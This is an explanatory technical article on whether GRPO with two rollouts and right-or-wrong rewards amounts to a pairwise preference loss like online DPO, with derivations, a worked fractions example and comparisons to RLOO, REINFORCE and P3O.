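# Is GRPO with two rollouts and right-or-wrong rewards a pairwise preference loss?

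## How GRPO and DPO turn scored answers into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training large language models. It samples several answers to one prompt, scores them, and trains the model to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. Developers use it widely for reasoning tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a slightly older method, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred over the other. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

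When GRPO samples only two answers and scores each as right or wrong, it looks much like DPO, because both methods make the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that GRPO with a group of any size is essentially a form of DPO on freshly generated answers. If they are right, much of the computation used for large groups may be unnecessary, which matters because generating answers is one of the main bottlenecks in this kind of training. Judging the claim requires the formulas for both methods and some of the older theory behind them.

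### A prompt, its answers and their rewards

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a *policy* $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, with parameters $\theta$. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy, including any reasoning. For the prompt "What is 5/6 − 1/3?", one rollout might convert 1/3 to 2/6 and arrive at 1/2, while another might subtract the numerators and denominators separately and arrive at 4/3.

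A *verifier* is a program that compares a response's final answer with a stored solution. It assigns a *binary reward* $r$ of 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. An exact text match would reject some correct answers, because the same number can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or 3/6. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore used an open-source toolkit that recognises equivalent forms.

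The *pass rate* $p$ is the probability that one rollout on a given prompt is correct. Suppose the model gets the fractions problem right a quarter of the time, so $p = 0.25$. The reward is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 otherwise, so the pass rate is also the expected reward, and the goal of training is to raise it. The trainer has no direct access to $p$, only to the rewards of the rollouts it samples.

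### REINFORCE, baselines and RLOO

Raising $p$ by gradient ascent requires the gradient of $p$ with respect to the parameters. The pass rate is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$ over all possible responses. The rewards do not depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, p=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

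The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the *score* of the response, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises its log-probability fastest. (This is a term from statistics, unrelated to the verifier's marks.) The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so we can estimate it by drawing a rollout and multiplying its score by its reward. REINFORCE, which R. J. Williams published in 1992, updates the parameters in the direction of this estimate. With binary rewards, its plain form learns only from correct rollouts, because the score of an incorrect one, such as the rollout that ended in 4/3, is multiplied by zero.

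The estimate is unbiased but noisy, so trainers usually subtract a number $b$, called a *baseline*, from every reward. The score averages to zero over the policy's own rollouts, so a baseline that does not depend on the rollout in question leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A baseline close to the average reward makes the multipliers small, so less of the randomness in the individual scores reaches the estimate. Setting $b=p$ cuts the average squared multiplier from 0.9 to 0.09 on a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, and from 0.25 to about 0.19 on the fractions problem. Importantly for the comparison with DPO, the baseline also gives wrong answers a negative multiplier, so each sampled 4/3 pushes its own probability down.

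The trainer still has to get $b$ from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback, uses a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward and is often about as large as the policy. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) needs no critic. It samples $G$ rollouts on the same prompt, where $G$ is the *group size*, and gives each rollout the mean reward of the others as its baseline:

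$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j .$$

The update is the average of $A_i^{\text{RLOO}}$ times the score of rollout $i$. Each rollout's baseline leaves out that rollout, so the two are independent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this keeps the estimate unbiased. If four rollouts on the fractions problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one has an advantage of 1 and each incorrect one has −1/3.

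RLOO is older than its use on language models. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) presented the idea in a workshop paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, and tried it on the travelling salesman problem, which involves finding a short tour through a set of points. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) also credits a 2014 paper by Salimans and Knowles. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues brought the method to language models in February 2024 with *Back to Basics*, which argued that PPO guards against an instability that hardly arises when training starts from a strong pre-trained model.

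### The GRPO objective

GRPO dates from the same month. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it, also as a way to do without a critic. The original experiment sampled 64 outputs per question and scored them with a trained reward model. The pairing with right-or-wrong verifiers became prominent with DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model of 2025. For one prompt, GRPO maximises

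$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\kappa\,D_{i,t}\Big\}\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $|y_i|$ its length in tokens and $t$ the position of a token within it.

The heart of the formula is $A_i$, the *group-relative advantage*:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\operatorname{sd}(r)},\qquad \bar r=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,$$

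where $\operatorname{sd}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group mean $\bar r$ is the baseline. Unlike RLOO's, it includes the rollout's own reward, but the difference comes to a constant: $r_i$ minus the group mean is always $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation is a larger departure. With binary rewards the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the share of correct rollouts in the group. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Every token of a rollout shares its rollout's advantage.

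If all the rewards in a group are equal, the fraction becomes 0/0. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) sets it to zero by convention, and implementations get the same result by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Every advantage in such a group, called a *silent group*, is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update.

The *probability ratio* $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the rollouts. It equals 1 at the first update on a fresh batch and moves away from 1 if further updates use the same rollouts. *Clipping* limits how far the objective pushes the ratio from 1. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push upward once its probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, and a token with a negative advantage gets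 no further push downward once its probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40.

The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of each rollout. If the correct solution of the fractions problem takes 50 tokens and a rambling wrong one takes 200, each token of the wrong solution has a quarter of the weight it would have in a 50-token response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, considered this a bias and proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO drops both the length factor and the division by the standard deviation. DAPO, another common variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens count equally. It also filters out silent groups, as shown in the objective in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025).

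Last comes the *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from straying far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. GRPO estimates it at each token as

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1,$$

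which is zero where the two models agree and positive elsewhere. The coefficient $\kappa$ (*DeepSeekMath* writes it as β) was 0.04 in the original experiment. Vojnovic and Yun point out a wrinkle: the estimate is unbiased only while the policy is still the one that produced the rollouts, and its gradient is not the gradient of the divergence it estimates. Many recipes for verifiable rewards now switch the penalty off altogether.

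To compare GRPO with DPO it helps to set most of this aside. If the trainer makes a single update per batch, as *DeepSeekMath* did, the ratio is 1 and clipping never acts. Even in PPO runs, which reuse their samples, Ahmadian and colleagues saw clipping take effect less than 5% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues leave out the KL penalty as a regulariser that does not change the core of the optimisation, which is exactly true only of recipes that set $\kappa$ to zero. The length factor is harder to wave away, because it changes the balance between a short right answer and a long wrong one. Without it, the GRPO update on one prompt is

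$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

and the only differences left between GRPO and RLOO are the constant factor and the standard deviation.

### The DPO loss

DPO predates GRPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) starts from the usual goal of training on human feedback, which is to maximise a reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that goal multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

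The second ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. In that difference the prompt-only term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model and no critic:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} .$$

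Here $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other one. When a verifier does the labelling, they form a *contrast pair*, one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt. A step of gradient descent moves the parameters along

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(s_+-s_-),$$

the score of the right answer, $s_+$, minus the score of the wrong one, $s_-$, times a weight. The reference model enters only through $m$, the margin by which the policy has already come to favour the right answer more than the reference model does. While the two models are identical, $m=0$ and $\sigma(-m)=1/2$. Suppose that training then doubles the probability of a rollout that ends in 1/2 and halves that of one that ends in 4/3. With β = 1, $\sigma(-m)$ drops to 0.2; with β = 0.1 it is still about 0.47. A large β thus makes the push fade after a small departure from the reference model, and a small β lets the policy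 travel further. Rafailov and colleagues considered this weighting important, since a naive version without it could make the model degenerate.

The original DPO method is *offline* because its pairs came from a dataset that people had labelled in advance. In *online DPO*, the trainer samples pairs from the current policy and labels them during training. Lanchantin and colleagues credit the first fully online versions to two papers from 2024. They describe the range from offline to online by $s$, the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO never refreshes this model ($s=\infty$), and online DPO refreshes it at every step ($s=1$). For *semi-online DPO*, which lies in between, they tried values of 5, 10 and 100. On mathematics problems, they sampled a pool of responses to each prompt and picked one correct and one incorrect response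 at random. They skipped the prompt if the responses were all correct or all incorrect, which in GRPO would make a silent group.

The choice of reference model is separate from the choice of $s$. Lanchantin and colleagues either kept the reference fixed or updated it together with the generating model. A fully online run can therefore still compute margins against the model from before training.

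### What the group is for

Both methods make right answers more likely relative to wrong ones, but researchers disagree about what GRPO gains from sampling many answers per prompt. In what Wu and colleagues (October 2025, revised January 2026) describe as the prevailing view, the group mean replaces PPO's critic and has to estimate the pass rate. Two rollouts can only give an estimate of 0, 1/2 or 1, so on this view GRPO needs large groups to work well. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) similarly treats the advantage as an estimate, one with a systematic error once training discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. That bias alone doesn't show which group size is best. Wu and colleagues themselves hold that the baseline's accuracy doesn't matter. They argue that a group only supplies pairs of right and wrong answers to contrast, and that extra rollouts only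 make the average over each kind of answer less noisy. On their view, two rollouts are the smallest group that can work, and a trainer with a fixed budget can use the remaining rollouts on more prompts.

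## The two-rollout update, derived step by step

Wu and colleagues base their case for two rollouts on a short piece of algebra. When rewards are only right or wrong, the GRPO update on a group with both correct and incorrect rollouts is a multiple of the difference between their average scores, correct minus incorrect. With two rollouts the multiple is always one half, and on average the update equals the gradient of the pass rate. This equality matters for the comparison with DPO because it makes it as reasonable to call GRPO with two rollouts (*2-GRPO*) plain REINFORCE as to call it a preference method.

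### Any mixed group reduces to a contrast

Suppose that $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, with $0<k<G$, and write $s_i$ for the score of rollout $i$. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Putting these into the formula for the group-relative advantage gives one value for all the correct rollouts and another for all the incorrect ones:

$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}} .$$

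The $k$ correct rollouts therefore have a total weight of $kA_+=\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, and the $G-k$ incorrect ones have a total weight of $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. The totals are equal and opposite because deviations from a group's own mean always sum to zero. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the mean scores of the correct and incorrect rollouts. Dividing by $G$, as the update does, leaves

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,s_i=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big).$$

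Bay and Yearick prove this identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* and point out that the coefficient is the group's standard deviation, which GRPO also divides by to compute the advantages. In the earlier group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, weighting each rollout's score by its advantage (1.73 or −0.58) and averaging over the group gives 0.433 times the difference of the score of the rollout that ended in 1/2 minus the average score of the three wrong ones.

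The two sides balance because the baseline is the group mean. Wu and colleagues write the update for an arbitrary baseline $b$, without dividing by the standard deviation. The correct side then has a total weight of $k(1-b)$ and the incorrect side $(G-k)b$, and these are equal only if $b=k/G$, the group mean. With a baseline of 0.5 on the same four rollouts, the right answer would get a weight of 0.5 and the wrong answers a total of 1.5, so the update would mostly push wrong answers down. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the size of the step. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, has a coefficient of $k(G-k)/G^2$, or 0.1875 instead of 0.433 on this group.

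The contrastive reading predates the finite-group identity. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived it using the true pass rate $p$ instead of the share of correct rollouts in a group. Leaving out the KL penalty, his version of the GRPO objective for one prompt is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho,1+\varepsilon)\,\mathbf 1_{r=1}\big]-\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\rho,1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf 1_{r=0}\big],$$

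where $\rho$ is the probability ratio of a whole response, $p$ is the pass rate of the policy that produced the rollouts, and each indicator $\mathbf 1$ picks out the correct or the incorrect responses. Mroueh concludes that GRPO reinforces right answers more than it penalises wrong ones when the pass rate is low, and does the reverse when it is high. That is true of individual answers. At a pass rate of 0.25 a correct answer has a weight of 1.73 and an incorrect one 0.58. But incorrect answers are three times as common at that pass rate, so the two sides still balance in total. The trainer doesn't know $p$ either, and in Mroueh's own training algorithm the share of correct rollouts takes its place, which leads back to the finite-group formula.

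### Two rollouts

With $G=2$ there is only one kind of mixed group, a contrast pair. Its mean reward is 1/2 and its standard deviation is also 1/2, so the correct rollout has an advantage of $(1-\tfrac12)/\tfrac12=1$ and the incorrect one an advantage of −1. The update is

$$\tfrac12\,(s_+-s_-).$$

If both rollouts are right or both are wrong, the pair is a *tie*, a silent group of two. Every contrast pair, with one right rollout and one wrong, has the same weight whether the prompt is easy or hard. In groups of four or more, however, a correct rollout gets a larger advantage when it is the only correct one than when there are several.

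Common training software computes advantages smaller in magnitude than ±1. The ±1 values assume a standard deviation that divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of rewards. The GRPO code in verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, uses PyTorch's default standard deviation, which divides by one less than that number to correct for estimating the mean from the same sample. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, in the TRL library, does the same. For rewards of 1 and 0, the corrected standard deviation is about 0.707, so the advantages are about ±0.707.

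The factor is the same for every contrast pair, so it doesn't affect the direction of the update, and a higher learning rate can make up for it. It could still skew a comparison between group sizes at the same learning rate, because the correction shrinks the advantages by 29% in a group of two but by only 3% in a group of 16. Wu and colleagues trained with verl's built-in GRPO and the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients according to their recent size, so the factor probably made little difference to their results.

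### A worked example

To follow the update by hand, suppose the model has only three possible answers to the fractions problem, 5/6 − 1/3: 1/2 with probability 0.25, 4/3 with probability 0.5, and 2/3 with probability 0.25. (A student who subtracts the numerators but keeps the 6 gets 4/6, or 2/3.) Only 1/2 is correct, so the pass rate is 0.25.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number $z_a$, called a *logit*, for each answer $a$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by $\pi(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The score of answer $a$ has the entry $1-\pi(a)$ for its own logit and $-\pi(b)$ for the logit of every other answer $b$. With the answers ordered 1/2, 4/3, 2/3, the score of 1/2 is (0.75, −0.5, −0.25) and the score of 4/3 is (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25).

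If the trainer draws 1/2 and 4/3, half the difference between these scores is (0.5, −0.5, 0). The update raises the logit of the right answer, 1/2, lowers the logit of the wrong answer, 4/3, by the same amount, and leaves the logit of 2/3 unchanged. With a step size of 1, the probability of 1/2 rises from 0.25 to 0.43 and that of 4/3 falls from 0.50 to 0.31. The probability of 2/3, a wrong answer the trainer did not draw, rises slightly from 0.25 to 0.26 because it gains a little of the probability that 4/3 loses.

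Other pairs correct this. The possible draws are:

| Pair | Probability | Change in the logits of 1/2, 4/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 4/3 | 0.25 | +0.5, −0.5, 0 |
| 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.125 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| A tie | 0.625 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Average over all draws | | +0.1875, −0.125, −0.0625 |

Only the answer 1/2 earns a reward, so the gradient of the pass rate is that answer's probability times its score, 0.25 × (0.75, −0.5, −0.25) = (0.1875, −0.125, −0.0625). This is exactly the average in the last row.

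### Why the average is the gradient of the pass rate

The same match holds for any policy and any pass rate. The chance that the first rollout is correct and the second incorrect is $p(1-p)$, and the reverse order is equally likely, so a contrast pair occurs with probability $2p(1-p)$. Let $\mu_+$ be the expected score of a correct response and $\mu_-$ that of an incorrect one. The expected update is then

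$$2p(1-p)\cdot\tfrac12(\mu_+-\mu_-)=p(1-p)(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

The REINFORCE formula gives the gradient of the pass rate as $\nabla p=p\,\mu_+$, because only correct responses earn a reward. The score also averages to zero over all the policy's responses, so $p\,\mu_++(1-p)\,\mu_-=0$, and hence $(1-p)\,\mu_-=-\nabla p$. Substituting both gives

$$p(1-p)(\mu_+-\mu_-)=(1-p)\,\nabla p+p\,\nabla p=\nabla p .$$

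Correct answers supply a fraction $1-p$ of the gradient, and incorrect answers supply the remaining $p$. On the fractions problem, three quarters of the expected update comes from raising the probability of correct answers and one quarter from lowering the probability of incorrect ones. With four or more rollouts, unlike with two, dividing by the standard deviation multiplies $\nabla p$ by a factor that depends on the pass rate.

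Wu and colleagues reach a similar result by looking at one rollout at a time. A correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 if its partner is wrong, which happens with probability $1-p$, and 0 otherwise, so its expected advantage is $1-p$. An incorrect rollout gets −1 if its partner is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected advantage is $-p$. Both equal the reward minus the true pass rate, which is the advantage a perfect critic would give. A single pair gives a very crude estimate of the baseline, but the errors cancel over many pairs.

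This weakens the contrast that Wu and colleagues draw between estimating a baseline and pairing right answers with wrong ones. They are right that two rollouts are enough for a valid update, but this also follows from the theory of baselines, because an inaccurate baseline doesn't bias the update if it is independent of the rollout.

### The same update as two-sample RLOO

In a group of two, RLOO's baseline for each rollout is the other rollout's reward, so the advantages are $r_1-r_2$ and $r_2-r_1$. For right-or-wrong rewards, these are 1 and −1 in a contrast pair and 0 in a tie, the same as in 2-GRPO.

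*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* treats the division by the standard deviation as the only step in GRPO's advantage that changes the objective. In a pair, subtracting the group mean leaves half the RLOO advantage. The standard deviation of a contrast pair is 1/2, so dividing by it restores the full RLOO advantage. In verl, the RLOO function returns ±1 for a contrast pair and the GRPO function returns ±0.707, but these still differ only by a constant factor.

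2-GRPO is therefore a special case of a method that Kool, van Hoof and Welling described in 2019 without reference to preferences. The equality also limits one argument in *It Takes Two*. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which GRPO outperformed methods with more accurate baselines, including RLOO, as a sign that baseline accuracy isn't what makes GRPO work. At a group size of two, GRPO has no such advantage over RLOO, because both assign the same credit to every rollout. Any difference between them in larger groups must come from the division by the standard deviation or from other parts of the training recipe, such as the treatment of length.

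### The same update as a pairwise preference

The preference reading is just as exact. Vojnovic and Yun show that with two rollouts the advantage is the sign of the reward difference, so all that matters is which rollout did better. They then rewrite the reward part of the objective as a contest between the new policy $\pi_\theta$ and the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that generated the rollouts:

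$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[P(y\succ y')-P(y'\succ y)\big],$$

where $P(y\succ y')$ is the probability that $y$ earns the higher reward. GRPO with two rollouts thus maximises the new policy's chance of beating the old one minus its chance of losing. Vojnovic and Yun note that, apart from constants, this is the preference part of Nash learning from human feedback, a 2024 method that treats alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the preferred answer.

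With a right-or-wrong verifier the contest has a simple result. The new policy wins when its answer is right and the old policy's is wrong, and it loses in the opposite case. If their pass rates are $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{old}}$, the objective is

$$p_\theta(1-p_{\text{old}})-(1-p_\theta)\,p_{\text{old}}=p_\theta-p_{\text{old}} .$$

Suppose the old policy solves the fractions problem 25% of the time and the new one 40%. The new policy wins 30% of the contests and loses 15%, and the difference of 15 percentage points equals the gain in the pass rate. The old policy's pass rate is constant during the update, so maximising this preference is the same as maximising the new policy's pass rate.

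Vojnovic and Yun also give a shorter form of the objective, twice the probability of winning minus one, for cases in which one response always beats the other. A verifier with two verdicts often produces ties (55% of the time in this example), so the shorter form is correct here only if a tie counts as half a win for each side. Without that correction, it would multiply the gradient of the pass rate by $2(1-p_{\text{old}})$ and so favour hard prompts.

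The pairwise update is also older than GRPO. In October 2023, four months before *DeepSeekMath*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, derived it from REINFORCE. (This is a different group from the one behind *It Takes Two*.) Their method, P3O, starts with the expected reward as the baseline and writes that expectation as a sum over a second response $y'$. This turns the policy gradient into an average over pairs:

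$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_{y,\,y'}\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\,\pi_\theta(y')\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y).$$

The names $y$ and $y'$ are interchangeable, so averaging this expression with its mirror image changes nothing and gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\tfrac12\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)\Big].$$

The expression in brackets is $\tfrac12(s_+-s_-)$ for a contrast pair and zero for a tie. Without clipping or KL penalties, P3O's update on right-or-wrong rewards is the same as 2-GRPO's. Wu, Zhu and colleagues point to an even earlier pairwise policy gradient, by Xu and colleagues in 2020.

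Wu, Zhu and colleagues used pairs because of how reward models are trained, not to save rollouts. A reward model trained on human comparisons learns only differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its rewards for one prompt doesn't change the information they carry. The constant cancels in P3O and DPO, but in PPO it can change the updates through the critic. They tested P3O on summarising Reddit posts and on answering questions, with models of one and six billion parameters. In question answering, P3O's answers won 57% of comparisons with PPO's, with GPT-4 as judge. In summarisation, DPO's KL divergence from the starting model was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. The P3O and DPO gradients multiply the same score difference by different weights, so this result suggests that the weight can matter in practice. But these runs used learned reward models,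 and P3O also had its own clipping rule, so they are only indirect evidence about training with a verifier.

### What the equality assumes

The formula $\tfrac12(s_+-s_-)$ describes the first update on fresh rollouts, which is the only one TRL makes by default, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. If the trainer reuses the pair, each score is multiplied by its answer's probability ratio. After the step of size 1 in the worked example, this ratio is 0.43/0.25, or about 1.7, for the right answer and about 0.63 for the wrong one. Without clipping, a second update would therefore give the right answer's score almost three times as much weight as the wrong answer's. With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the second update would be zero because both ratios are already outside the limits.

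The result for the average holds in more cases than the formula for each pair. Without clipping, Vojnovic and Yun's objective remains $p_\theta-p_{\text{old}}$ however far the new policy has moved, so its gradient is still the gradient of the current pass rate. This holds only if the objective uses the probability ratio of the whole response. GRPO multiplies each token's term by that token's own ratio, which gives the same result at the first update but only an approximation afterwards.

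The rollouts must also come from the policy itself. If trainers sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or exclude improbable tokens, the score no longer averages to zero over the rollouts and the derivation above fails. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling their training rollouts at a temperature of 1 and excluding no tokens. A KL penalty, if the recipe has one, adds a separate term that can move the policy even when a pair is tied.

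Length causes the most trouble, because Wu and colleagues keep GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each rollout in their definition of 2-GRPO. Take the earlier lengths of 50 tokens for the right answer and 200 for the wrong one, and suppose that the policy has no other responses. A contrast pair then produces

$$\frac12\left(\frac{s_+}{50}-\frac{s_-}{200}\right).$$

The correct answers' share of the expected update, $(1-p)\nabla p$, is now divided by 50, and the incorrect answers' share, $p\nabla p$, by 200. The expected update becomes

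$$\left(\frac{1-p}{50}+\frac{p}{200}\right)\nabla p .$$

At a pass rate of 0.25, the factor in front of $\nabla p$ is about 0.016. It would be 0.020 if both responses had 50 tokens, and about 0.009 if the right answer were the longer one. The update still points along the gradient of the pass rate, but the prompt's influence on training now depends on how long its right and wrong answers are.

With several wrong answers of different lengths, the direction of the expected update changes too. In the three-answer policy, this happens if 1/2 and 4/3 take 50 tokens each and 2/3 takes 200, assuming for simplicity that the first token determines the rest of the answer. Multiplied by 50 for comparison, the expected changes in the logits of 1/2, 4/3 and 2/3 are +0.176, −0.148 and −0.027, while the gradient of the pass rate has +0.1875, −0.125 and −0.0625. The logit of 2/3 falls less than half as much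 as it would under the gradient. Since the logit of 4/3 falls much further, a small step along the expected update makes 2/3 *more* probable, whereas a small step along the gradient makes it less probable.

The example fits the criticism by Liu and colleagues, which verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* summarises as a bias towards artificially long responses, especially incorrect ones. Their remedy, Dr. GRPO, makes the expected two-rollout update proportional to the gradient of the pass rate again. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which is only a partial remedy. This gives the right and wrong answers within each pair equal weight, but it gives less weight to pairs with long answers, so the average update still departs from the gradient whenever lengths vary.

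## How close the two-rollout update is to online DPO

On a contrast pair, 2-GRPO moves the parameters along half the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers. Online DPO moves them along the same difference, but with a weight that depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If the trainer resets the reference to the current policy before every step, the two updates are equal apart from the constant β. If the reference stays fixed, they agree only at the start of training and can lead to different policies.

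### The first step

A DPO step on a contrast pair moves the parameters along $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(s_+-s_-)$. The logistic weight $\sigma(-m)$ comes from differentiating the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin $m$. The remaining factor, $\beta\,(s_+-s_-)$, is the gradient of the margin. The reference contributes nothing to this gradient because its probabilities don't depend on $\theta$. The margin is $m=\beta h$, where the *log-ratio gap* $h$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference for the right answer minus the same log-ratio for the wrong one.

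When the policy and the reference are the same model, $h=0$ and the logistic weight is 1/2. The update is then $\beta\cdot\tfrac12(s_+-s_-)$, which is β times the 2-GRPO update. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) uses the same fact to bound how much the first DPO gradient can differ between two sets of pairs, and makes no claim about later steps.

The average updates match too. If both methods draw two rollouts per prompt and skip ties, contrast pairs are equally common, so the expected DPO update is $\beta\nabla p$. This version of online DPO is therefore REINFORCE on the pass rate. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places DPO outside the policy-gradient family because it starts from a different objective and needs no rollouts during training. That is fair for offline DPO, but DPO with fresh pairs and a fresh reference belongs in the family.

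They also remove β's usual role. In ordinary DPO, β determines how strongly the reference constrains the policy. When the reference moves at every step, $h$ is always zero when the trainer computes the gradient, so β only scales the step. At β = 0.1, plain gradient descent would need ten times the learning rate to match 2-GRPO. The Adam optimiser removes most of this factor, though not all of it if epsilon, the small constant in its denominator, is large compared with the gradients. Lanchantin and colleagues raised epsilon because their DPO runs often became unstable.

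The equality has a few other conditions. DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, while the original GRPO averages them, so the match is exact only with Dr. GRPO's treatment of length. The pair must also be the only two rollouts on the prompt. Choosing a right and a wrong answer from a larger pool, as Lanchantin and colleagues did, changes how often each prompt contributes. Finally, trainers may average over the batch differently. Out of 256 prompts with a pass rate of 0.25, about 96 will have one right and one wrong answer. A DPO trainer who drops the other prompts and divides by 96 instead of 256 takes a step about 2.7 times as long, in the same direction.

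### After the policy moves

Now suppose the reference stays fixed, β is 0.1, and the log-ratio gap of some pair has grown to 20. The margin is then 2, and DPO's logistic weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.12. In 2-GRPO, a fresh contrast pair has a weight of 0.5 however far training has gone.

A gap of 20 means the odds of the right response against the wrong one have grown by a factor of almost 500 million. Long responses get there quickly because the gap adds up over tokens. If both solutions have 200 tokens, the gap reaches 20 when each token of the right one becomes 5% more probable and each token of the wrong one 5% less. With 2,000 tokens, changes of 0.5% are enough. The same β therefore restrains training much sooner on long chains of reasoning than on short answers.

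The weight can also rise, because late in training the policy may sample a wrong answer that it has learned since the reference was fixed, and whose probability has grown more than the right answer's. At a gap of −20 the weight is 0.88, over seven times its value at +20. Online DPO with a fixed reference therefore gives more weight to new mistakes than to those that training has already made rarer, while 2-GRPO weights both equally.

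The three-answer policy for the fractions problem shows the effect on the average update. The policy gives 1/2, 4/3 and 2/3 probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Suppose that it started from a reference model with probabilities of 0.06, 0.88 and 0.06, and that β is 1. Training has already worked hard against 4/3, so the pair of 1/2 and 4/3 has a margin of about 2 and a weight of 0.12. The right answer and 2/3 have grown by the same factor, so their pair still has a weight of 0.5. The expected changes in the logits are:

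| Method | 1/2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-GRPO | +0.1875 | −0.125 | −0.0625 |
| Online DPO, fixed reference | +0.0925 | −0.030 | −0.0625 |
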